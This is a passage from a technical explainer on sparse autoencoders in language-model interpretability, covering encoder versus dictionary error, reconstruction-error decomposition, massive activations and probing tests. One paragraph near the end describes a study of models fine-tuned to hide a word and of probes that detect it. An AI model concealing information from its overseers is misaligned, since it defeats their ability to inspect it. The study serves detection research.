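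Whenever the first feature was active in the training data, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test data, they came from the second half. Every feature appeared in training, but an encoder that relied on the features that usually occurred with the first feature to detect it would fail the test.

The search method was FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. For a fixed dictionary D, it looks for the code that minimises

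½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

It starts with a code of zeros. For codes that can't be negative, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute x − Dz, the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained.
2. Take the inner product of this remainder with every dictionary direction, multiply by a step size η, and add the results to the code.
3. Subtract ηλ from every value, and set any negative values to zero.
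4. Before the next round, move the code a little further in the direction it has just moved, which speeds up the search.

The earlier directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) show the effect. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, plain projection gives scores of 1 and 0.6, so the second latent fires falsely. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.625, the first round of FISTA gives (0.56, 0.31). The next four rounds give (0.66, 0.22), (0.75, 0.13), (0.82, 0.05) and (0.88, 0), and the values settle at (0.9, 0). The second value falls because the first latent accounts for more of the activation each round, which leaves less for the second. The first value settles 0.1 below the true strength because of the sparsity penalty.

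Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method by the average correlation between the features' true strengths and the values of the latents matched to them. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations with 50 to 10,000 features, and at least 0.83 on new combinations. This rules out information loss in the model as the main problem. The autoencoders' own codes scored about 0.15 to 0.4, and FISTA on the same dictionaries did little better. Dictionaries learned with FISTA scored about 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. Changing λ across three orders of magnitude didn't close the gap either, so the researchers attribute it to the dictionary.

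The encoder may be the main source of error even when the dictionary is close to correct. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA on that dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations of features. In another experiment, also with 100 features, TopK's own codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations. If the two runs are comparable, most of that shortfall is encoder error. The paper's appendix also calls the encoder the bottleneck in a set of tests with 50 to 200 features.

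In a toy version with three features in two dimensions, an encoder with an extra layer recovered the feature strengths almost perfectly for combinations seen in training. It got the new combination completely wrong because it mapped those activations onto combinations from the training data. A more powerful encoder can therefore score better on ordinary data without handling unusual inputs any better.

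At 5,000 features, every method learned the directions poorly, with average cosines of about 0.2 to 0.35. But these tests used only 5,000 training activations with ten active features each, so each feature appeared about ten times. That may be too few to learn its direction, so the result is weak evidence about autoencoders trained on hundreds of millions of tokens. The smaller tests don't have this weakness. With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 activations barely improved the TopK and ReLU autoencoders, while a dictionary learned with FISTA was nearly perfect with 1,000.

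### When a better encoder helps

The amortisation gap is the extra error a standard encoder makes compared with searching for the best code for each activation. O'Neill and colleagues (2024) found that searching for codes while keeping the dictionary fixed substantially improved recovery, which seems to contradict the claim that the dictionary is the problem.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in a single experiment. They trained autoencoders on a million synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each, then replaced the encoder with FISTA. The table shows the average cosine between learned and true directions, followed by the average correlation between the codes and the true strengths.

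| Autoencoder | True features | Match of directions | Codes from encoder | Codes from FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

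A better encoder helps a lot when the dictionary is nearly right, and hardly at all when it is badly wrong. In an experiment with poor dictionaries, errors will therefore seem to come from the dictionary, even if the encoder would also have failed with a good one. It is safer to conclude that the encoder was making errors when a search on the same dictionary greatly improves the codes.

Reconstruction error alone would not have shown the difference. The ReLU autoencoder with 3,072 features had an FVU of 0.34, and replacing its encoder reduced this to 0.12, so most of the error came from the encoder. The BatchTopK autoencoder that found 3 of 3,200 features had almost the same FVU, 0.33, but its dictionary was almost entirely wrong.

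### Searching for codes during training

Encoder error may also cause basis failure. Training updates the dictionary using the current codes, so poor codes can push the directions the wrong way. Choi and colleagues therefore removed the encoder from training. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, computes each code with FISTA and then refits the non-zero values without the sparsity penalty. In the two-direction example, this refit would turn the 0.9 back into 1. The method then updates the dictionary, adding a penalty on latents that fire together and have very similar directions.

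Choi and colleagues tested the method in 16 synthetic settings, with up to 12,288 features and with equal or very unequal firing rates. It recovered the features and codes almost perfectly in all of them, including settings where the six autoencoder designs used for comparison did badly. A similar procedure used by Barin-Pacela and colleagues failed at 5,000 features, but the amount of data may explain much of the difference. Even with 12,288 equally common features, each one appeared about 4,900 times in Choi and colleagues' data.

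On real activations from Pythia-160M, FISTA alone with 12,288 latents left 9,767 that never fired and explained only 69% of the variance. Refitting the values raised the explained variance to 92% and left no dead latents, but 3,191 were near-duplicates. Adding the penalty on similar latents removed the duplicates. The improvement therefore came from the combination, not from better codes alone.

Choi and colleagues had no true features to compare with in two language models and two vision models, so they measured how well dictionaries from different random seeds agreed. The average cosine between matched latents was 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average for the other designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement between the codes was 13.3% higher than for the best alternative. In the synthetic tests, dictionaries that agreed more across seeds were also closer to the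 true features (correlation 0.90).

Agreement between runs can't rule out absorption, because every run could absorb the same features. The synthetic features in this study occurred independently, so none of them occurred only when another did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". If some did, a correct dictionary and a dictionary with absorption could both reconstruct the data perfectly. The penalty on similar latents would not favour the correct one, since an absorbed pair never fires together.

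### From synthetic data to language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried dictionaries learned with FISTA on two language models, using eight text-classification datasets. They trained a classifier on each method's codes and another on the raw activations:

| Model | FISTA dictionary | Autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

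The margin on Pythia-70M is about as large as the variation between random seeds, and training used only 50,000 tokens. The result on Gemma 2 2B is stronger, because the FISTA dictionary beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets. But a classifier can combine many latents, so it can be accurate even if no single latent matches a feature.

These tests compared complete methods and did not swap the encoder while keeping the dictionary fixed, so they can't separate encoder error from basis failure. The next section covers a closer counterpart to the swap, which uses a search method called gradient pursuit on Gemma autoencoders. The test with new combinations has no language version yet, because no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts.

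Synthetic results also depend heavily on how researchers generate the data. TopK did far better than the other designs on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, but it recovered fewer correct directions than ReLU on data with 6,144 features in 768 dimensions. On Gemma 2 2B, partly random versions of TopK came about as close to the trained version as partly random versions of other designs came to theirs, so Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup.

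A single synthetic counterexample is enough to refute the rule that good reconstruction means a correct dictionary, but it can't show how often real latents are wrong, because that depends on the unknown number and arrangement of a model's features. Cosine similarity with a single true direction also can't measure whether a dictionary has recovered variables that are represented along curves.

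## What the reconstruction error of language-model autoencoders contains

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but they can compute an autoencoder's reconstruction error on each token. The error is the vector x − x̂, so it has a direction as well as a size. It may contain features the dictionary lacks, structure no sparse dictionary can represent, and mistakes the autoencoder adds.

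Larger dictionaries reduce the error but may never remove it. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 activations, and the fit improved substantially when they added a constant for error that remains however many latents are used. In their formula, FVU levels off at about 0.20 for k = 32 and about 0.16 for k = 512. They suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason. These floors are extrapolations, and the size of the remaining error does not show what it consists of.

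### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the error according to how well a linear map can predict it from the activation:

1. Run the autoencoder on many activations and compute the error e = x − x̂ for each.
2. Find the d × d matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to e on average.
3. Call Bx the linear error and e − Bx the nonlinear error.
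4. Add Bx to the reconstruction and measure the variance that is still unexplained. This is the nonlinear FVU.

A simple case shows why the linear part of the error might indicate missing latents. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features and the dictionary has latents for only the first two. The error is then f₃w₃, which is entirely linear because multiplying any activation by the fixed matrix w₃w₃ᵀ gives it exactly. But an encoder's mistakes depend on which latents it switches on, so a fixed matrix can't fully predict them.

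Engels and colleagues applied this to 329 autoencoders from Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They fitted the linear maps on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations and tested them on the rest. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct.

The linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. The share was lower for wider dictionaries and for higher L0. Feature shrinkage, where the reconstruction is systematically too short, doesn't explain this predictability. If the map only corrected shrinkage, its output would point in almost the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between the two was around 0.5.

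The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear probe on the activation explaining 70 to 95% of its variance. A sum of perpendicular features wᵢ would produce this result if each feature had a fixed strength sᵢ whenever it was active. The squared length would then be the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, which equals the inner product of the vector with Σ sᵢwᵢ over all features. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the errors consist largely of features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. Token identity, the length of the activation and the model's loss predicted the error's size much less accurately, except in the first few layers, where token identity did better than the activation.

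### Estimating absent features and encoder error

At a fixed L0, larger dictionaries had less linear error, while the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. At some other layers, the nonlinear FVU was also somewhat lower in larger dictionaries.

Engels and colleagues then fitted the total FVU at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, for autoencoders with an L0 of about 60, with a power law in the number of latents plus a constant. They attribute the part above the constant to absent features, since it should vanish as the dictionary grows. The constant was higher than the nonlinear FVU, so some linear error would remain even with a very wide dictionary.

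To estimate encoder error, they kept each dictionary fixed and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit that adjusts the values of all the selected latents each time it adds one. The search used as many latents for each activation as the original encoder had. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear FVU hardly changed.

| Part of the error | How it is estimated | What it may contain |
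|---|---|---|
| Absent features | The part of the fitted curve that shrinks with dictionary size | Features without a latent |
| Remaining linear error | The gap between the curve's constant and the nonlinear FVU | Dense structure, such as noise or features that a few directions can't represent |
| Nonlinear error | What is left after adding Bx to the reconstruction | Mostly mistakes in the learned directions and values |
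| Encoder error | The drop in nonlinear FVU under gradient pursuit | Mistakes that a better search can correct |

The small gain from gradient pursuit does not rule out the encoder as a source of error, because a badly wrong dictionary can hide encoder errors, as it did in the synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues. The estimate also leaves out encoder errors that the linear map can correct. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit mostly removes such errors, including shrinkage, which would explain why it lowers total FVU but not nonlinear FVU.

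### How different the two parts are

Engels and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear error in three ways. They first repeated the length test on each type of error across all 329 autoencoders. The squared length of the nonlinear error was notably harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

They then took an existing autoencoder whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new autoencoder on each error. The new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. Latents trained on the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher than those trained on the nonlinear error in an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when a latent fires.

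Both comparisons may favour the linear error because of how it is defined. It is a fixed linear map of the activation, whose squared length is almost perfectly predictable, so the linear error probably shares some of that predictability whatever its cause. A difference of five points is also small when both autoencoders left more than half the variance unexplained.

The third test found no clear difference between the two parts of the error. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, prediction loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore contains information that the model uses, even if no linear map can predict it.

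### Why the labels are not a diagnosis

A linear map of the activation can partly predict an autoencoder's error even when the autoencoder isn't missing a latent. Suppose an autoencoder has a correct latent for each of two perpendicular features, whose strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but it can use only one latent at a time. It keeps the stronger feature and drops the weaker one. When the second feature is strong, the first is more likely to be dropped, so the activation helps predict the error. The best linear map explains 37.5% of the error's variance in this example.

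A missing latent can also cause nonlinear error. In the earlier example of two rare features that point in opposite directions, suppose the dictionary has a latent only for the first. The error is zero when only the first feature is active and equals the second feature's contribution when only the second is active. The best linear map explains only half of this error, although all of it comes from the missing latent.

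Engels and colleagues found a similar problem with synthetic data. They built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and left some directions out to imitate a small dictionary. They added no noise, so missing features were the only source of error. If the method were reliable, the reconstruction and the linear error together would explain the same share of variance however many directions were missing, but that share dipped when an intermediate number was missing. The method therefore mistook some missing features for nonlinear error.

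The method worked much better on activations built from an autoencoder's own latents. Engels and colleagues fed reconstructions back into the autoencoder, removed some latents, and added known amounts of noise to either its input or its output. Noise in the input represented dense structure, and noise in the output represented the autoencoder's mistakes. The estimates for the two correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. This is encouraging if a model's features are arranged like the latents of its autoencoders, but the decomposition was partly meant to help find out whether they are.

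Later results fit the original interpretation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and compared them with Gemma Scope, which covers general text. The specialised autoencoders left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it. Both results would be expected if these autoencoders had used their latents to learn clinical features that Gemma Scope lacks. However, the comparison uses the same decomposition, so it is also unclear here what the linear and nonlinear error contain.

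### Stitching small and large dictionaries

A larger dictionary can reduce the error by representing something new or by representing the same things in finer detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguish these cases by moving latents between autoencoders, a method they call stitching. They add a latent from a large autoencoder to a smaller one, keeping its encoder and decoder directions unchanged, and measure the new reconstruction error.

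If the small autoencoder already represents the feature, the stitched version includes it twice. A feature of strength 1 that both latents reconstruct correctly comes out at strength 2, which adds a squared error of 1. If the small autoencoder lacks the feature, the extra latent supplies it and the error falls.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classify latents by how closely their decoder directions match any direction in the smaller dictionary. They call a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. The threshold is 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma Scope.

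In an earlier account of the experiment, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, give the counts for adding each of 1,536 latents to an autoencoder with 768:

| Latents in the larger dictionary | Error falls when added | Error rises when added |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

The cosine is a good guide for novel latents but a poor one for reconstruction latents, almost a third of which also lowered the error. Some of these may carry new information despite the similar direction. Others may add to values that are too small, because the sparsity penalty in these autoencoders shrinks them. If the small autoencoder gives a feature of strength 1 a value of 0.8, a duplicate with a value of 0.3 brings the total to 1.1 and cuts the squared error from 0.04 to 0.01. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold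 somewhat arbitrary.

One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller dictionary, a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. The small autoencoder's mean squared error was 0.59 higher on tokens where the "make sure" latent was active than on other tokens, while the large autoencoder's was only 0.29 higher. The small autoencoder therefore failed to capture something specific to these tokens, which its average error did not show.

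Adding all 657 novel latents reduced the small autoencoder's error by almost 10%. The full autoencoder with 1,536 latents had an error 18% lower than the small one's, so the novel latents accounted for roughly half of that improvement. The comparison is rough because adding latents without removing any also raises L0. It still suggests that the curve fitted by Engels and colleagues overestimates absent features, since some of the reduction in error with dictionary size comes from finer latents for things already represented.

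Leask and colleagues swap in the reconstruction latents instead of adding them. They link latents across the two dictionaries when their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, then replace each linked group in the small dictionary with its counterpart in the large one. This lowers L0 on average, because the large dictionary needs fewer active latents to represent similar information. They moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups. Both changes reduced the error on average.

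Some latents in the large dictionary were linked to several latents in the small one, which suggests that they combine features. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The second autoencoder rewrote each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions and explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. A larger dictionary can therefore add features that the smaller one missed while also merging features that the smaller one kept separate. Both changes can reduce the error, but merging also introduces basis failure.

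### Whether the error is worse than random noise

Researchers can also measure an error by its effect on the model's predictions. They replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token predictions with the originals. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

In early tests on GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the activation. The autoencoders' errors seemed to lie in the directions that most affected the predictions, and some researchers called these errors pathological.

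Lee and Heimersheim argue in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) that the comparison was unfair. A random vector spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, while real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Much of the random noise therefore falls in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model may be less sensitive to changes there. Almost any realistic change of the same size would then look harmful by comparison.

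An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline moved each activation towards another activation, real or artificial. This also removes part of the original activation, and the removal alone has a large effect. Lee and Heimersheim avoided the removal by taking the difference between two other activations, scaling it to the right length and adding it to the original. They used real activations in one version and random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones in the other.

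On about two million tokens, both baselines generally changed the predictions about as much as the reconstructions did, though the match varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, the reconstructions had nearly the same effect as the artificial baseline. The evidence that autoencoder errors are unusually harmful is therefore weak, at least for GPT-2 small. The errors are still about as harmful as a realistic change of the same size to the activation, which fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that both parts of the error raise the model's loss.

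Other experiments on GPT-2 suggest that activations have structure that a list of latents leaves out. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations by adding latents together. These behaved more like real activations when they matched some of the statistics and geometry of real codes. But they lacked the plateaus found around real activations, where a small change hardly affects the model's output. An activation may therefore depend on which latents occur together in ways these statistics miss.

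### When one direction dominates the score

FVU can be very low even when the autoencoder reconstructs most of the activation's structure badly, because a single direction can account for nearly all the variance. This can happen when a language model produces massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this direction, the first principal component, accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

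Let w₁ be this direction's share of the variance, and let content FVU be the fraction of variance unexplained in all the other directions. Then

FVU = w₁ × FVU along the dominant direction + (1 − w₁) × content FVU

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, because it carries so much of the training loss. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves

content FVU ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

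If w₁ is 0.9, a reported FVU of 0.02 means a content FVU of 0.2. The autoencoder explains 98% of the total variance but only 80% of the variance outside one direction.

In the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, with 64 active latents per token, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. The approximation would overestimate content FVU if the dominant direction also had a sizeable error. For example, if FVU were 0.02 in every direction, content FVU would be 0.02, but the approximation would give 0.2. Computing content FVU directly avoids this problem.

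The table also gives results for bypass, a method that handles the dominant direction separately.

| Model | w₁ | Reported FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.969 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.967 | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.776 | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.206 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.693 | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.215 |

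The Qwen autoencoders have a reported FVU about 180 times lower than those for Gemma 2 9B, but they have the highest content FVU in the table.

This affects some published dictionaries more than others. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, so a dominant direction is unlikely to explain the results of Engels and colleagues. The median was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope developers had removed activations of extreme length before training, and when Delisle and Tan did the same for evaluation, the ratio fell to about 1.03. OpenAI's autoencoders normalise each activation before encoding it. For one of them, the ratio was 1.03 on normalised activations and 10.9 on the originals. FVUs from different reports are therefore hard to compare unless both reports state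 which tokens they include and how they scale the activations.

### Many dictionaries for one direction

Even a perfect reconstruction of the dominant direction doesn't determine which latents represent it. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can reconstruct a signal along one direction with zero error. Take a signal of strength a along the unit direction v, and any unit direction u perpendicular to v. Two latents with directions

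d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u

d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

and a value of a/(2 cos θ) each add up to exactly av, because their parts along u cancel. Both u and the angle θ are free choices. At 60 degrees, each latent has a value of a. A second autoencoder that uses a different perpendicular direction can reconstruct the same signal with latents whose cosine with the first pair is only 0.25.

This is basis failure with zero error, and it also creates interference. With a = 1 and θ = 60 degrees, the two latents have an overlap of −0.5. Their own terms add up to 2 and their cross terms to −1, so effective interference is large even though the activation contains only one signal. Removing one latent leaves as large an error as removing both, and three quarters of that error lies along u, where the activation has no component.

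Trained autoencoders showed this pattern. In each of the ten models, 38 to 106 latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction, and at most 2.6% of these had a match in an autoencoder trained from a different random seed. These latents make up only about 1% of the active dictionary, but they dominate the top ranks when researchers rank latents by how much removing them harms the model. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run.

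TopK does not penalize large values, so it does not favor one latent along v over several that partly cancel. The sum of the two values above is a/cos θ, which is smallest when both latents point along v. Delisle and Tan therefore added a small penalty on the sum of the values. On GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction error barely changed (content FVU went from 0.1394 to 0.1387).

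Bypass subtracts each activation's component along the dominant direction, trains the autoencoder on the rest, and adds the component back to the output. The autoencoder then doesn't have to use latents to reconstruct that component. In three of the models, standard autoencoders used about 63 of their 64 active latents on the dominant direction whenever a token had a massive activation.

With bypass, content FVU fell by 34% for Qwen and by 1 to 5% for the other models tested. The loss caused by inserting the reconstruction into the model fell by 44% for Qwen and by 1 to 11% for the others. Bypass passes on one extra number alongside its 64 latents, which gives it a small advantage. With 63 latents, it kept 99% of the gain for Qwen and 68 to 80% for three other models.

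The most important latents also became much more reproducible. In the models where they had been less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, the share of the top 50 that recurred across seeds rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But even with bypass, only 44–68% of each dictionary's latents recurred, so the dominant direction explains just part of the disagreement between runs.

Correcting FVU in this way makes the size of the error easier to judge, but a low content FVU doesn't rule out a wrong dictionary, just as low error didn't in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues. Content FVU is also an average over all tokens and all the remaining directions, so checking whether the error contains a particular concept requires a test for that concept.

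## Tests of whether the information is still there

Researchers usually test whether a concept is still represented by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a text mentions a shovel, from a network's internal vectors, or activations. If a latent doesn't fire on a text that mentions a shovel, but a probe can still predict the mention from the activations, the model hasn't lost that information.

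### Probing the activation, code, reconstruction and error

Researchers can train the same kind of probe on the activation x, the code z, the reconstruction x̂ and the error e = x − x̂. Since z, x̂ and e are all functions of x, none of them can contain information that x lacks. If a probe finds a concept in x but not in x̂, the autoencoder has probably dropped it.

A linear probe multiplies the vector by a set of weights w and compares the result with a threshold. Two identities then show where its signal comes from:

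w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

w · x̂ = w · b + Σ_j (w · d_j) z_j

The first identity splits the score into the part the autoencoder kept and the part it left out. Suppose a shovel raises w · x by 1 on average, w · x̂ by 0.3 and w · e by 0.7. The autoencoder has dropped 70% of the signal this probe uses. A new probe trained on x̂ might still identify every shovel, because a difference of 0.3 is enough if little else varies in that direction. The second identity shows how much of the remaining signal each latent supplies.

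Even if a linear probe can detect a concept in the error e, the reconstruction x̂ may still contain it. If an autoencoder shrinks every activation x by 20%, then x̂ = 0.8x and e = 0.2x, and a linear probe works equally well on all three vectors.

A linear probe's failure on x is also ambiguous, as the earlier example of two rare features pointing in opposite directions showed. A nonlinear probe can detect such cases, but it may also compute something the model never did. For example, given an activation that represents two numbers, it could learn to tell whether their sum is odd.

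Probes can also succeed by memorising their training data. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of up to 2,305 examples. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy on new examples, preferably with new words. Another control is to give each word an arbitrary label and train the probe in the same way. If the probe predicts those labels on new occurrences of the same words, it has enough capacity to memorise vocabulary, and its success on the real concept is weaker evidence that the information is there.

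### What comparisons of activations and codes have found

Probes on codes usually use only a few latents. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes the standard method, which picks the latents whose average values differ most between the two classes and trains a linear probe on them. This works well if one latent matches the concept, but it can fail if fifty latents each carry a small part of it.

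Earlier work had reported advantages for probes on autoencoder codes over probes on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on many datasets and found that the advantages disappeared against stronger baselines. Latents did poorly on complex concepts and when the test data differed from the training data. Autoencoders with a lower L0 also gave worse probes.

A later study that the paper cites did find that probes trained on codes outperformed the baselines on safety-relevant datasets. Those probes used all the latents and several tokens, while the baselines used a single token, so the extra tokens may explain the difference.

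A worse probe score on the code doesn't show that the autoencoder lost the information, because the probe may have had too few latents. It is also weak evidence against the latents themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that even a model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) has a clearer case of a concept without a latent. A linear probe on the physics model's activations predicted errors in the reconstructed angle with an AUROC of 0.925, meaning it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 92.5% of the time. No single latent passed the study's validation tests for the same task. The probe's result rules out loss in the model, but the comparison favored the probe, which had labels and could combine all 256 dimensions. A probe on the reconstructed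 activations would show whether the autoencoder had dropped the information or divided it among several latents.

An autoencoder's complete codes can retain much of the information needed to classify images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) used linear probes to sort images into 100 classes from either a vision model's features or the autoencoder's codes. Accuracy was lowest for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, but most CLIP accuracies were still above 0.85.

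Bolik and colleagues compared activations and codes without training a probe. They grouped words by similarity, using either the raw activations or the sets of active latents, and measured how well the groups matched human categories such as birds. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.43 with activations and 0.30 with latents. In Gemma 3 27B, the best autoencoder scored slightly higher than the activations, 0.44 against 0.40. The sets leave out the latents' values, which may explain Llama's lower score.

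A successful probe may also have learned something other than the concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied language models fine-tuned to hide a particular word. Linear probes on the activations could identify which of five words a model was hiding, even when the model's vocabulary readout didn't reveal it. However, each model hid only one word, so a probe could succeed by recognising traces of the fine-tuning. Testing the probe on a newly fine-tuned model with the same hidden word would be a better check.

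### How adjectives silence a noun's latents

Adding "yellow" to "shovel" can turn off many of the noun's latents, but it is unclear whether the activation loses any information about shovels. Bolik and colleagues used the sentence "This is a …" so that only the noun phrase changed. Their loss rate counts the noun's latents that turn off, but not the new ones that the adjectives turn on.

If latents worked like a list of properties, a yellow shovel would activate the shovel latents and some for yellow. Autoencoders trained on synthetic activations mostly behaved this way. With 10 to 100 nearly perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, the latents for a pair of features closely matched the combined latents for each feature alone. Because these features occurred independently and barely overlapped, the test shows only that autoencoders can preserve such lists under easy conditions.

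The typical loss rates of 20 to 60% come from eight language models. After a single adjective, the rate generally rose with depth and levelled off at about 50%. It rose by about 20 percentage points as adjectives were added, but the first adjective usually had the largest effect. In TopK autoencoders, such as those for GPT-2 small, some loss is unavoidable because a new latent can become active only if another drops out.

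The share of lost latents that had been active in earlier layers was roughly 60% in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and about 80% in Mistral 7B. Mistral had autoencoders for only a few layers, however. In the Gemma models, most of these latents had been active on the noun itself.

This suggests the model had computed much of the missing information before the layer in question. But an autoencoder trained on one layer can misfire on another, where the activations may have different lengths and directions. The figure would be more convincing if compared with the rate at which unrelated latents fire on the same earlier layers.

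#### What a score near zero means

Bolik and colleagues then looked at the encoder scores of the latents that had been active earlier. They called a score near zero if it lay between −θ and θ, and negative if it was below −θ. For JumpReLU autoencoders, θ was the latent's own threshold, and for the others it was 0.1. The figure of 80% near zero comes from Gemma 3 270M, and the pattern varied across models:

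| Autoencoder and model | Scores a lost latent can have | Most common result on the noun |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, Gemma 3 | Anything up to its threshold | Near zero |
| ReLU, Mistral 7B | Zero or below | Negative |
| TopK, GPT-2 small | Anything too low to be among the k highest | No clear pattern |

The activation rules could explain part of this variation. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 counts as near zero at a score of 1.9, even though it almost fired. A ReLU latent would be active at that score, so it can count as near zero only between −0.1 and 0. A TopK latent can be inactive at a score well above 0.1, which puts it in neither group.

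A score of zero doesn't mean that the feature is absent either, because scores include the encoder's offset. If the offset is −0.5, a latent scores zero when the dot product of its encoder direction and the activation is 0.5.

#### Testing interference as the cause

Adding "yellow" could also lower the scores of shovel latents through interference. Bolik and colleagues simulated this in four steps:

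1. Take the activation on the bare noun.
2. Add up the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents, each multiplied by a random number. The numbers ranged from 0 to 10, from −5 to 5 or from −10 to 0.
3. Rescale the sum to the length of the original activation and add it to that activation.
4. Encode the result and count the lost latents.

Bolik and colleagues ran this simulation 50 times for each example, with up to 2,000 latents in the sum. In the Gemma models, positive multipliers produced loss rates similar to those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers, while the other two settings had little effect. But the simulated losses did not grow with depth as the real ones did. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, all three settings caused heavy losses, although the effects of real adjectives were similar across all the models. They concluded that interference probably contributes but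 doesn't explain the whole pattern.

The simulation only roughly imitates the effect of an adjective. It adds a vector of the same length as the activation, which may be far longer than the one "yellow" adds, and it uses latents unrelated to the adjective.

With positive multipliers, even small overlaps between decoder directions add up. If the average cosine between them were 0.01, a sum of 1,500 would have about 92% of its squared length along their average direction, regardless of which latents the run picked. The results might then mostly reflect that one direction. A closer test would add the latents that "yellow" activates, at the strengths they have in the sentence.

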